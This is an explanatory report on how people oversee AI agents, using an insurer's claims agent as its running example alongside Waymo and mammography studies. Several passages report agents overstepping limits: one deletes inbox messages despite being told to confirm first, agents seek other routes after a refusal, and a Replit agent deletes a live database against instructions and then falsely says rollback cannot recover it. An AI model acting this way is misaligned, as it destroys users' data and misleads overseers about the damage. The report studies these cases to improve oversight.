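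The insurer could allow for inflated ratings if successes were still reliably rated above failures. But the three models rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure only 51–58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Asking the models to look for bugs before rating a solution cut the share of failures they rated at 70% or more from 72% to 45%. For GPT, however, this lowered the ratings of good and bad solutions about equally, so it did not help identify the bad ones.

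Newer models have not consistently fixed this. Rabanser and colleagues found modest gains on airline tasks but no clear improvement on general-assistant tasks, where some of the most recent models were worse than earlier ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

A confidence threshold misses the errors the agent is sure about. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared ways to select answers to financial questions for review when there was capacity to check 20% of them. Selecting by the confidence visible in the model's output caught 7–25% of the confidently wrong answers, while selecting at random would have caught about 20%. Using signals from inside the model caught 26–40%, but a company that rents a model usually can't read its internal states.

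*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that, in long research tasks, agents' stated confidence predicted failure much better after they had changed direction for the last time. Before that, a low confidence rating is a weak reason to call a reviewer.

### Using a separate checker

A separate checker is a program that examines the agent's work and decides whether it can go ahead. It reviews every case equally thoroughly, and it can be designed so that the agent's justifications don't influence it. Anthropic's checker for Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't use them to get something approved.

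In an early version, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the 17% is a rough figure. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A claims checker could likewise mistake a customer's "please sort this out" for consent to a low settlement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

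Checkers can also miss the same errors as the agent. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models from different companies to predict, before any work began, whether a task would succeed, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. An insurer that adds a second and third checker may get more agreement without catching more errors.

A checker can instead learn from past cases which kinds of cases a model tends to get wrong. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a trained program that sorts online shopping data and sends 21.7% of cases to people. The main model would have been right on about 40% of those cases and about 76% of the rest.

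Suppose the insurer trains such a flag on the claims its experts have judged, and it catches 70% of unusual claims and 5% of routine ones. It sends 350 unusual and 475 routine claims to reviewers each day, 825 in all. If the flag is no better than chance at finding errors within each type, the 350 contain 42 errors and the 475 contain one. With a hit rate of 75%, it compares with other choices as follows:

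| Claims reviewed each day | Errors among them | Errors caught | Saving after review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 825 at random | 6.5 | 5 | $3,200 |
| 825 chosen by the flag | 43 | 32 | $57,800 |
| All 500 unusual claims | 60 | 45 | $86,000 |

The flag finds more than six times as many errors as random choice for the same work, even though more than half the claims it sends are routine. Reviewing 825 claims takes about four hours of each reviewer's day. Filling the rest of an eight-hour day with 775 claims picked at random from the remainder would give reviewers only three more errors to find. If the extra work lowered the hit rate from 75% to 50%, reviewers would catch 23 errors a day instead of 32.

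Even with the flag, 47 of the day's 79 errors get through. Reviewers miss 11 of these, and the other 36 never reach a person. The example also assumes that the insurer's flag picks out errors better than the shopping router did. The flag sends people 8% of the claims and 54% of the errors, while the router sent them 22% of the cases and 41% of the errors.

The insurer would do best to combine four methods. The flag would select most of the cases that reviewers see, and fixed rules would send them large payments and refusals. The agent could also ask a person when it needs help, and a small random sample would measure what the other methods miss. These methods only help if someone is free to review the cases.

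### When many cases arrive at once

Unusual cases often arrive together, so a company that staffs for the average day is short of people just when the agent is least reliable.

This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, which affected nearly a third of the city. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Waymo (2026) told the state's regulator that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 PM, the requests began to far exceed their usual volume and the answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM.

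The cars recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. Not all were at dark signals, and some were caused by heavy traffic or other drivers. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff retrieved the rest. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand. Its account doesn't give the number of requests or how long they took to answer, so it can't show how many more staff would have been enough.

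Waymo's normal staffing leaves little spare capacity for such a day. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The agents answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously, so one person can serve about 43 cars as long as few of them request help at once. If a tenth of the fleet sent requests at the same moment, each person would have about four to answer.

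Waymo described two fixes in the filing, neither of which was to hire more people. It added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, so that it can respond sooner. It also built a way to mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In effect, a person can now give one answer for hundreds of cars that would otherwise have sent separate requests.

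The insurer's 20 reviewers can do 200 reviews an hour. On an ordinary eight-hour day they receive about 103 claims an hour, so they look overstaffed. Suppose a hailstorm raises this to 400 an hour for three hours. Reviewers finish 600 of the 1,200 claims that arrive in that time, leaving a backlog of 600. If they take claims in order of arrival, the last claim to arrive during the surge waits three hours. Once arrivals return to normal, reviewers can reduce the backlog by only about 97 claims an hour, so clearing it takes more than six hours.

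Reviewers could prevent the backlog by spending three minutes on each claim instead of six, but the hit rate would probably fall, and the queue display wouldn't show it. The insurer would do better to start with the claims where a review is likely to save most, and to call in adjusters from other departments. It could also borrow Waymo's approach and have a senior adjuster rule once on how the policy treats hail damage to solar panels. Reviewers should check that ruling on a few dozen claims before the agent applies it, because a mistake would spread to every similar claim.

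### When nobody answers

Even with good planning, some requests will get no answer in time. The agent then needs a safe default, an action that does acceptably little harm when nobody responds. Waymo's cars waited where they were, which is reasonable for one car expecting a quick reply but worked badly when many cars did it at once.

Aurora (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, described a different default in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey. Its remote specialists can only advise a truck, and the company requires the truck to remain safe if they do not respond for any reason, for example by pulling off the freeway. This is the company's own account, and it includes no figures on how often trucks have had to do this or how well it went.

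Software agents can stop more easily. If Anthropic's checker blocks Claude Code three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide. If the agent is running without a user to ask, the system ends the process.

Stopping to hold a payment protects the insurer's money, but it may leave the baker's family in a flooded kitchen. A better default would be to pay at once for an emergency plumber and a few nights in a hotel, hold the disputed claim for the ovens, and tell the family when to expect a decision. The insurer should set the default for each type of claim according to how much harm a delay does and whether it could recover a wrong payment. It should never treat a reviewer's silence as approval, because that would approve the most claims without review on the days when reviewers are busiest.

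The insurer also has to enforce the default outside the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route after someone refuses a request. If the payment system releases money only with a reviewer's approval, the agent can't pay a held claim by trying another route.

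## Spotting an agent's error

The insurer's figures so far are based on the assumption that reviewers catch 75% of the errors they see. The rate for real reviewers depends on what they know, how often errors turn up and how the screen presents the agent's work.

### What a reviewer has to know

Suppose the agent proposes to pay $9,400 for the burst pipe in the house with the bakery. In its summary, the agent reports that the household policy covers water damage, the repair estimate matches the photographs and the payment allows for the $500 deductible. The settlement is wrong, even though the arithmetic is right and the summary reads well.

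A reviewer who knows insurance would ask whether a household policy covers equipment that earns money, since many exclude it. A reviewer who has settled hundreds of burst pipe claims would notice three ovens on the estimate, because an ordinary kitchen has one. Knowing the agent's habits also helps. If the agent tends to use the first policy it finds, the reviewer will look for a second, and in this case there is one. Finally, the reviewer has to know where to find evidence that did not come from the agent. The reviewer can check the agent's reading of the photographs by looking at them or phoning the baker, but not by relying on the agent's summary.

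An experienced adjuster already knows about policies and kitchens, though that knowledge fades without practice. Adjusters still have to learn which mistakes the agent tends to make, so the insurer needs to collect the errors it finds, show them to its reviewers, and start over when it changes the model.

### Measuring detection

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the insurer's reviewers wrongly reject 39 of the 782 correct settlements they see each day. They also reject 32 of the 43 wrong ones, so more than half of their rejections are mistaken. Including the errors that are never flagged for review, they catch 41% of the day's 79 errors.

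The sensitivity index, written d′ and read "d-prime", combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage to the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(75%) is 0.674 and z(5%) is −1.645, which gives the insurer's reviewers a d′ of 2.32. Someone who objects at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and therefore a d′ of 0.

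The index separates skill from willingness to object. Imagine that every claim strikes a reviewer as more or less suspicious, that wrong settlements seem more suspicious on average, and that the reviewer objects to anything above a certain level. Lowering that level catches more errors and raises more false alarms, but the reviewer is no better at telling claims apart, and d′ stays the same. (The formula assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for correct and wrong claims, which is only roughly true.) All three groups of reviewers below have a d′ of 2.32:

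| Reviewers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Daily saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to object | 50% | 1% | 21 | 8 | $42,200 |
| As assumed so far | 75% | 5% | 32 | 39 | $60,500 |
| Quick to object | 90% | 15% | 39 | 117 | $65,600 |

The saving is what remains after deducting $100 for each false alarm, but not the cost of the reviews. The insurer would gain about $5,000 a day just by persuading its reviewers to object more readily. But three out of four of their objections would then be wrong, and they might stop trusting their own doubts.

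If reviewers catch fewer errors and also raise fewer false alarms, they have probably become reluctant to object, and new instructions may be enough. If they catch fewer errors but raise at least as many false alarms as before, they have become worse at telling errors from correct actions, and they need better evidence, more training or a rest.

### Rare errors

People often miss things that they rarely see. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of search displays that contained a target from 50% to 1% in 2005, misses rose from 7% to 30%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes that experiment and lists later ones that found the same effect with baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards. Cox (2026) writes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rarity typically lowers false alarms as well as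 hits, which means that much of the effect is a growing reluctance to flag anything.

If the effect carries over to claims, a good flag both puts more errors in front of the insurer's reviewers and helps them catch a larger share of the errors they see. About one claim in 127 is wrong in a random selection, compared with one in 19 among flagged claims. The earlier comparison assumed that reviewers would catch 75% of the errors in either group, which was probably too high for random selection.

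Each type of error can still be very rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who are used to catching wrong deductibles might therefore still miss a much rarer type of error.

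Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote can increase the number of missed errors. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students picked out cancerous white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If three people are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is higher than *p* only when *p* is above one half. With hit rates of 75%, three of the insurer's reviewers would catch 84% of errors by majority vote. The real gain would be smaller, because reviewers who rarely see errors tend to miss the same ones.

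Asking people for probabilities worked better than asking for a yes or no. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling app, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Majority votes of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When people gave probabilities, and the researchers averaged nine answers and corrected them for a tendency to guess too low, misses fell to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. The correction requires some cases with known answers. For the insurer, raising the hit rate on an unusual claim from 75% to 91% would save about $38, but the eight extra reviews would cost $64.

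Researchers have tried many other remedies with little success. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including making people wait before answering, filming them, and showing them which parts of the display they had not looked at. Asking people which item most resembled the target eliminated the effect, but it came back when they had to decide whether that item was the target.

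Planting extra targets can help people find real ones, but mainly the kind that was planted. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. For every 250 real displays, the researchers added 50 with a known T and told students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment, where students looked for both T and O, they improved mainly on the letter that was planted more often. At the same ratio, the insurer would plant 165 wrong settlements among its 825 claims, at a cost of $1,320 a day. These would also test its reviewers, but planting errors in deductibles would do little to help them find a bakery. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier attempt with bursts of frequent targets also raised false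 alarms.

Studies differ somewhat on why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, gave 60 people 1,420 displays each and regularly asked whether their thoughts had been on the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect, which would favour short shifts and varied work. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) instead attributes many misses to hasty answers that people can correct when they have the chance. If so, holding approved payments for an hour, with an undo button, could let people catch some errors with little downside.

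In nearly all these experiments, people searched pictures for something they could recognise. An adjuster searches documents for an error nobody has described, so the effect may be larger or smaller in an adjuster's work.

### When the agent answers first

A reviewer usually sees the agent's settlement before forming an opinion, which makes automation bias more likely, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice and to miss problems it does not flag. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a research review, found this bias in experts as well as beginners and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

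*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested whether experience protects people from accepting an AI's errors. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing a grade they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggested grades were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

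| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. The radiologists saw a suggestion every time, so the gap between the columns combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the help of right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, so the figures do not carry over directly to a real system.

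A pilot study from July 2026 compared the same mammogram readers with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers first worked alone, then six weeks later used a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. On cancers that the system failed to mark, their median hit rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, puts the readers' median experience at 14 years.

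But the same readers correctly cleared more of the healthy women whom the system had wrongly marked, 39% with the AI compared with 21% without it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that when AI marked aneurysms that were not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. These percentages are based on only 30 readings per group in each condition.

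Experience therefore seems to protect people fairly well against a machine's false alarms, but much less against its omissions. A senior adjuster would probably dismiss a baseless fraud warning from the agent, but might miss the bakery because nothing in the summary draws attention to it.

AI support can still improve people's average results. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, it raised radiologists' average accuracy on 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer. But when an insurer's agent settles claims by itself, reviewers add nothing on the claims it gets right. Their value depends on how well they handle the agent's errors, and in these experiments AI support made people perform worse when the AI was wrong.

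#### Deciding before seeing the answer

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. Working out a claim from scratch might take 15 minutes instead of 6. At 825 claims a day, that comes to 206 hours, but the insurer's 20 reviewers have only 160. Reviewers could instead record only which policy applies and roughly what the claim is worth. If that added two minutes to each six-minute review, the day's reviews would take 110 hours.

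People can still give up a correct view after seeing the machine's. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who judged mammograms first and then saw an AI assessment. Some changed their grade because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. The insurer could at least keep both the reviewer's answer and the agent's, and send large disagreements to a second reviewer who would not know which answer was the agent's.

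Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before they accept advice. These reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's advice did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. An insurer could require reviewers to name the policy clause that covers a claim before approving payment. A reviewer would struggle to do that for the bakery's ovens without noticing the problem, but might paste the usual clause into the hundredth windscreen claim without reading it.

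The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch has suggested other safeguards, including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities could do harm if an agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, as it was for most of the agents described earlier.

### Fluent drafts and missing facts

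Language models write smoothly whether or not they are right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Fluency probably also makes automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

People miss errors in fluent drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, and that the group sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least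 one reply containing an error. Rarity can't fully explain these misses, because more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The study didn't compare these drafts with clumsier ones, so it can't show how much fluency mattered.

Omissions are particularly hard to find because the reviewer has nothing to look at. AI checkers also struggle with omissions, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found with notes of medical consultations. The researchers removed a fact from a note and asked an AI judge to score both versions against the transcript. Among judges that gave one overall score, the best rated the incomplete note lower only 53–65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A different system listed the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note, then checked whether the note included each one. It rated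 the incomplete note lower 79% of the time.

Even with a list, the best method in that study caught only a little over a third of incomplete notes at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Still, an insurer could use the idea. A program that had not seen the settlement could list the facts in the photographs and documents, such as "three ovens" and "shop sign in window". The reviewer could then check how the settlement deals with each fact. The list would have to be short, because a reviewer with 6 minutes can't check 40 facts.

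### Long action logs

Some of an agent's errors may be visible only in its log, which can run to hundreds of lines. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that reviewing finished code may never reveal that an agent ran a command or read a password. Similarly, a claims agent could open another customer's medical records and still pay the right amount.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find errors with such a log. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system that lists an agent's plans and actions beside screenshots as the agent operates a web browser.

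In one study, people ran three tasks at the same time and could correct the agent as it worked. The result was still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the person believed a log entry showing three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two.

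The researchers then replaced the long log with three kinds of summary. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps. A *citation* display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, such as that a museum visitor would bring no guests. With each display, people judged three finished answers, two of which were wrong, and could open the full log at any time.

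| Display | Wrong answers spotted | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little besides that process. The specification did best, and some people liked that it showed what the agent had failed to find. But it took the longest, and some found it confusing to see requirements without the steps behind them. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences.

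For the last study, the researchers built a new screen around the specification that linked each requirement to the evidence in the log, and compared this screen with the ordinary log. Twelve new people judged four answers with each, two right and two wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new screen and 73% with the log, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. When people correctly spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen and 271 with the log.

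The published averages imply that people spotted 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either screen. The small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms, so the new screen did not help people catch more errors. It did raise their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7. That is higher than the 4.2 they reported when they correctly rejected one.

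The green ticks may be partly to blame. The screen ticked a requirement whenever the agent logged it as met, even if it wasn't, so people saw a verdict along with the evidence. The insurer could instead put the photograph of the three ovens beside the policy clause and leave the reviewer to compare them. The study did not test a version without ticks, and people would lose the quick overview they liked.

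### Shortcuts that experienced people take

Laboratory participants have less at stake than people who depend on an agent's work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of the users worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

These developers began overseeing an agent before it started work. They set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and many agreed on a plan with it or broke the work into small pieces to test separately. One would write the crucial lines of code himself when the agent's plan kept missing the point. The developers put most of their effort into reviewing the result and rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because small tasks finish quickly.

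Developers found the code hard to review because they had not written it. One who wanted only to change a font size spent a long time working out how the code fitted together. The developers also had to review the code again after every correction, since the agent might have changed something else while fixing the problem. In *Hedwig* (2026), a survey of 21 experienced users, 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their understanding of the code.

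To save time, the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used four shortcuts:

- *Judging the plan instead of the work.* This assumes that the agent did what it planned, which it may not have done.
- *Relying on tests.* If the code passed its tests, developers took it to be correct. Several acknowledged that this is only as safe as the tests. An insurer's automatic check that a payment stays below the policy limit would pass the $9,400 settlement.
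- *Skimming.* Developers glanced over summaries, lists of changes and the agent's explanations for anything odd. This catches errors that look odd, but the bakery settlement doesn't.
- *Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects.* One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, and they "looked legit".

The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Some developers matched their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that colleagues would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. Such shortcuts would suit cases involving windscreens better than those involving burst pipes.

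Trusting an agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most worrying shortcut in unusual cases, because people check least on the subjects they know least about. One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but two agents can make the same mistake. A reviewer who knows the subject would be a safer check. A motor specialist who happens to be free may approve the $9,400 in good faith, while an adjuster from the commercial team would probably question the second oven.

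## Taking over and putting it right

A reviewer checking the $9,400 settlement for the burst pipe notices the three ovens and realises that a household policy shouldn't pay for them. The insurer already counts this as an error caught and $2,000 saved, but nobody has yet worked out what the family should get.

Suppose the damage comes to $9,900, of which $6,300 is for the ovens. The agent subtracted the household policy's $500 deductible from the full amount and got $9,400. The household policy should pay $3,100, the other $3,600 less the deductible. The family's business policy, which has a $1,000 deductible, should pay $5,300 for the ovens. The right total is $8,400, so the agent's figure is $1,000 too high. A reviewer who strikes out the ovens and approves the rest will underpay the family by $5,300, which is a worse mistake than the agent's.

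The rule for when a review pays for itself must therefore also include the share of caught errors that reviewers put right. If that share is 80%, the threshold rises from 0.53% to 0.67%, and the insurer loses about $13,000 a day on errors that its reviewers noticed and then mishandled.

Repairs also take time. The insurer's reviewers object to 71 settlements a day, 32 wrong and 39 correct, and can't tell which are which until they have looked into each one. At 45 minutes each, this adds 53 hours to the 82.5 hours of reviewing. The reviewers have 160 hours, so the work still fits, but each now has little more than an hour to spare instead of nearly four.

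### The steps of an intervention

An intervention has six steps, although people may have to combine some of them in an emergency:

1. *Stop or contain.* The reviewer holds the payment and keeps the agent away from the claim. This requires knowing what the agent can still do and what a sudden stop would leave half finished, such as a repair booked with a contractor whom nobody has paid.
2. *Rebuild the picture.* One odd detail is enough to reveal an error, but the reviewer now needs to know everything the agent did. Suppose it has also emailed the family an offer of $9,400 and closed their claim on the business policy as a duplicate. The skill is piecing together a sequence of events from records, including some that the agent didn't write.
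3. *Diagnose.* The agent may have overlooked the business policy, or found it and misread it. The reviewer has to think of several explanations and test them, instead of settling on the first that fits.
4. *Correct.* The reviewer settles the claim by hand, which is the adjuster's old job. It also requires access to both policies and the authority to pay from them.
5. *Check side effects.* Someone has to reopen the business claim and explain the new figure to the family. The skill is knowing which other people and systems have relied on the wrong result.
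6. *Decide whether the agent may resume.* If the agent routinely overlooks business policies, it will make the same mistake tomorrow and has probably made it before. Judging this takes knowledge of the agent more than knowledge of insurance.

A reviewer can detect an error just by recognising that something looks wrong, but most of the later steps require the reviewer to produce something, such as an explanation or a correct settlement. Someone who is good at detecting errors may be poor at the later steps, so a high detection rate doesn't show that an insurer's reviewers can correct the errors they find.

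### Recovering a deleted database

A repair in July 2025 required little technical skill. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. According to his online posts at the time, the agent deleted the app's live database even though he had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent then reported that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved version, could not recover the data. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

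Lemkin could recover the data because an earlier version had survived the deletion and because he checked the agent's account of the damage. If he had believed that account, he might have spent days rebuilding data that he could restore in minutes. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones, which would keep such a mistake from reaching live data.

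This is one user's account of one incident, and databases are unusually easy to restore. An insurer can roll back a claim record in the same way, but it can't unsend an email, and it may struggle to recover a payment that the family has already spent. An organisation relies more on the skill of the person who steps in when it can undo less automatically.

### Situation awareness

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening in a process, what it means and what is likely to happen next. On the bakery claim, a reviewer with good situation awareness would know that the agent has emailed an offer, understand that the family is now counting on $9,400, and expect them to order new ovens soon. People who have been watching an automated system may have trouble both detecting a failure and understanding the state of the system. These are listed as separate difficulties in slides from SA Technologies,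 the firm of Mica Endsley, an engineer who developed much of the theory.

Endsley and Kiris studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People carried out a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend decisions. There were five levels of automation:

| Level | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without help |
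| Decision support | The person, with advice from the system |
| Consensual | The system, if the person agrees |
| Monitored | The system, unless the person objects |
| Full automation | The system alone |

The expert system then failed, and people had to make the decisions themselves. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the loss most likely came from changing from actively working on a problem to passively receiving answers.

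People are unlikely to lose a skill during a short laboratory task, so the study suggests that taking over is hard even for someone whose skills are intact. If so, an insurer can't solve the problem just by hiring experienced adjusters. However, the harm the study found was delay, which matters less for insurers because most claims aren't urgent.

A later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), tested more ways of dividing the work in a simulated control task. People recovered less well from a failure when the system had been carrying out the actions for them. Because the main appeal of agents is that they carry out actions, this result is discouraging for their oversight.

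### Choosing how much to take over

The person who steps in doesn't always have to do the whole job. The main forms of intervention make different demands:

| Form | What the person does | Time needed | What the person must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Answers the agent's question | Seconds to minutes | The fact in question and how the agent will use the answer |
| Approve | Accepts or rejects a proposed action | Seconds to minutes | The likely result and the alternatives |
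| Edit | Changes the plan or the result | Minutes or longer | The goal, the work so far and what else the change affects |
| Take direct control | Does the task | As long as the task takes | The current state, and how to do the task by hand |
| Shut down | Ends the agent's work | Seconds | What the agent will leave unfinished |

The times are approximate and depend on the task. Giving advice looks the least demanding because the agent still does most of the work, but the adviser also sees the least of the situation. Shutting the agent down is quick, though someone may then have to take direct control.

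Companies that run driverless vehicles give their remote workers different amounts of control. Waymo's workers advise the car, and Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey in a February 2026 letter that the average time from a car's request to the answer is "a matter of seconds". May Mobility's workers can suggest driving choices or approve ones that the vehicle proposes. Tesla's workers can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office on seven such companies.

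Direct control depends much more on a fast connection than advice does. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found none on how much delay makes advice dangerous. Waymo has built a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

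Sometimes the remote options are not enough. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way. An organisation that relies on advice still needs someone who can reach the system and operate it by hand. For the insurer, that means an adjuster who can issue a payment without the agent.

### The school bus in Austin

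On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a person a request for help, as its designers would want, but the person gave the wrong answer.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the events in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 on a clear morning, the bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. The empty Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.

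The Waymo sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car drove past, and the worker replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

The NTSB has established what the worker was asked, but its preliminary report doesn't describe what was on the worker's screen. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) says that remote workers can generally see live video from a car's exterior cameras and a 3D model of its surroundings, and can rewind the video. This worker may not have had a clear view of the stop arms, and may not have used the rewind.

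Senator Markey's office asks whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The worker was in Michigan, and Waymo's workers without US licences are in the Philippines. Waymo says the typical one-way delay from its US centres is 150 milliseconds, which would matter little because the bus was stationary, although the connection could have been unusually bad that morning.

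A lack of specialist skill probably wasn't the problem either, since any competent driver can recognise a school bus with its stop arms out. A worker with that ability can still fail to use it through haste or inattention. Waymo measures its workers on speed as well as accuracy, which could encourage quick answers, but there is no evidence that it did so here.

The question could have been better. It combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. It also left out that the car would drive on if the answer was no. A clearer version would have been "Are the stop arms out? If you answer no, I will pass the bus", though nobody has tested whether this wording would have changed the answer.

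Waymo says in its letter that its cars can reject a worker's advice, and this car didn't. A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect. But when it requests help because its reading of a bus's signals is uncertain, it has less to check the answer against. Waymo could require a second worker to confirm any answer that would send a car past a possible school bus, because waiting a few more seconds would do little harm.

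#### A repair that may have been incomplete

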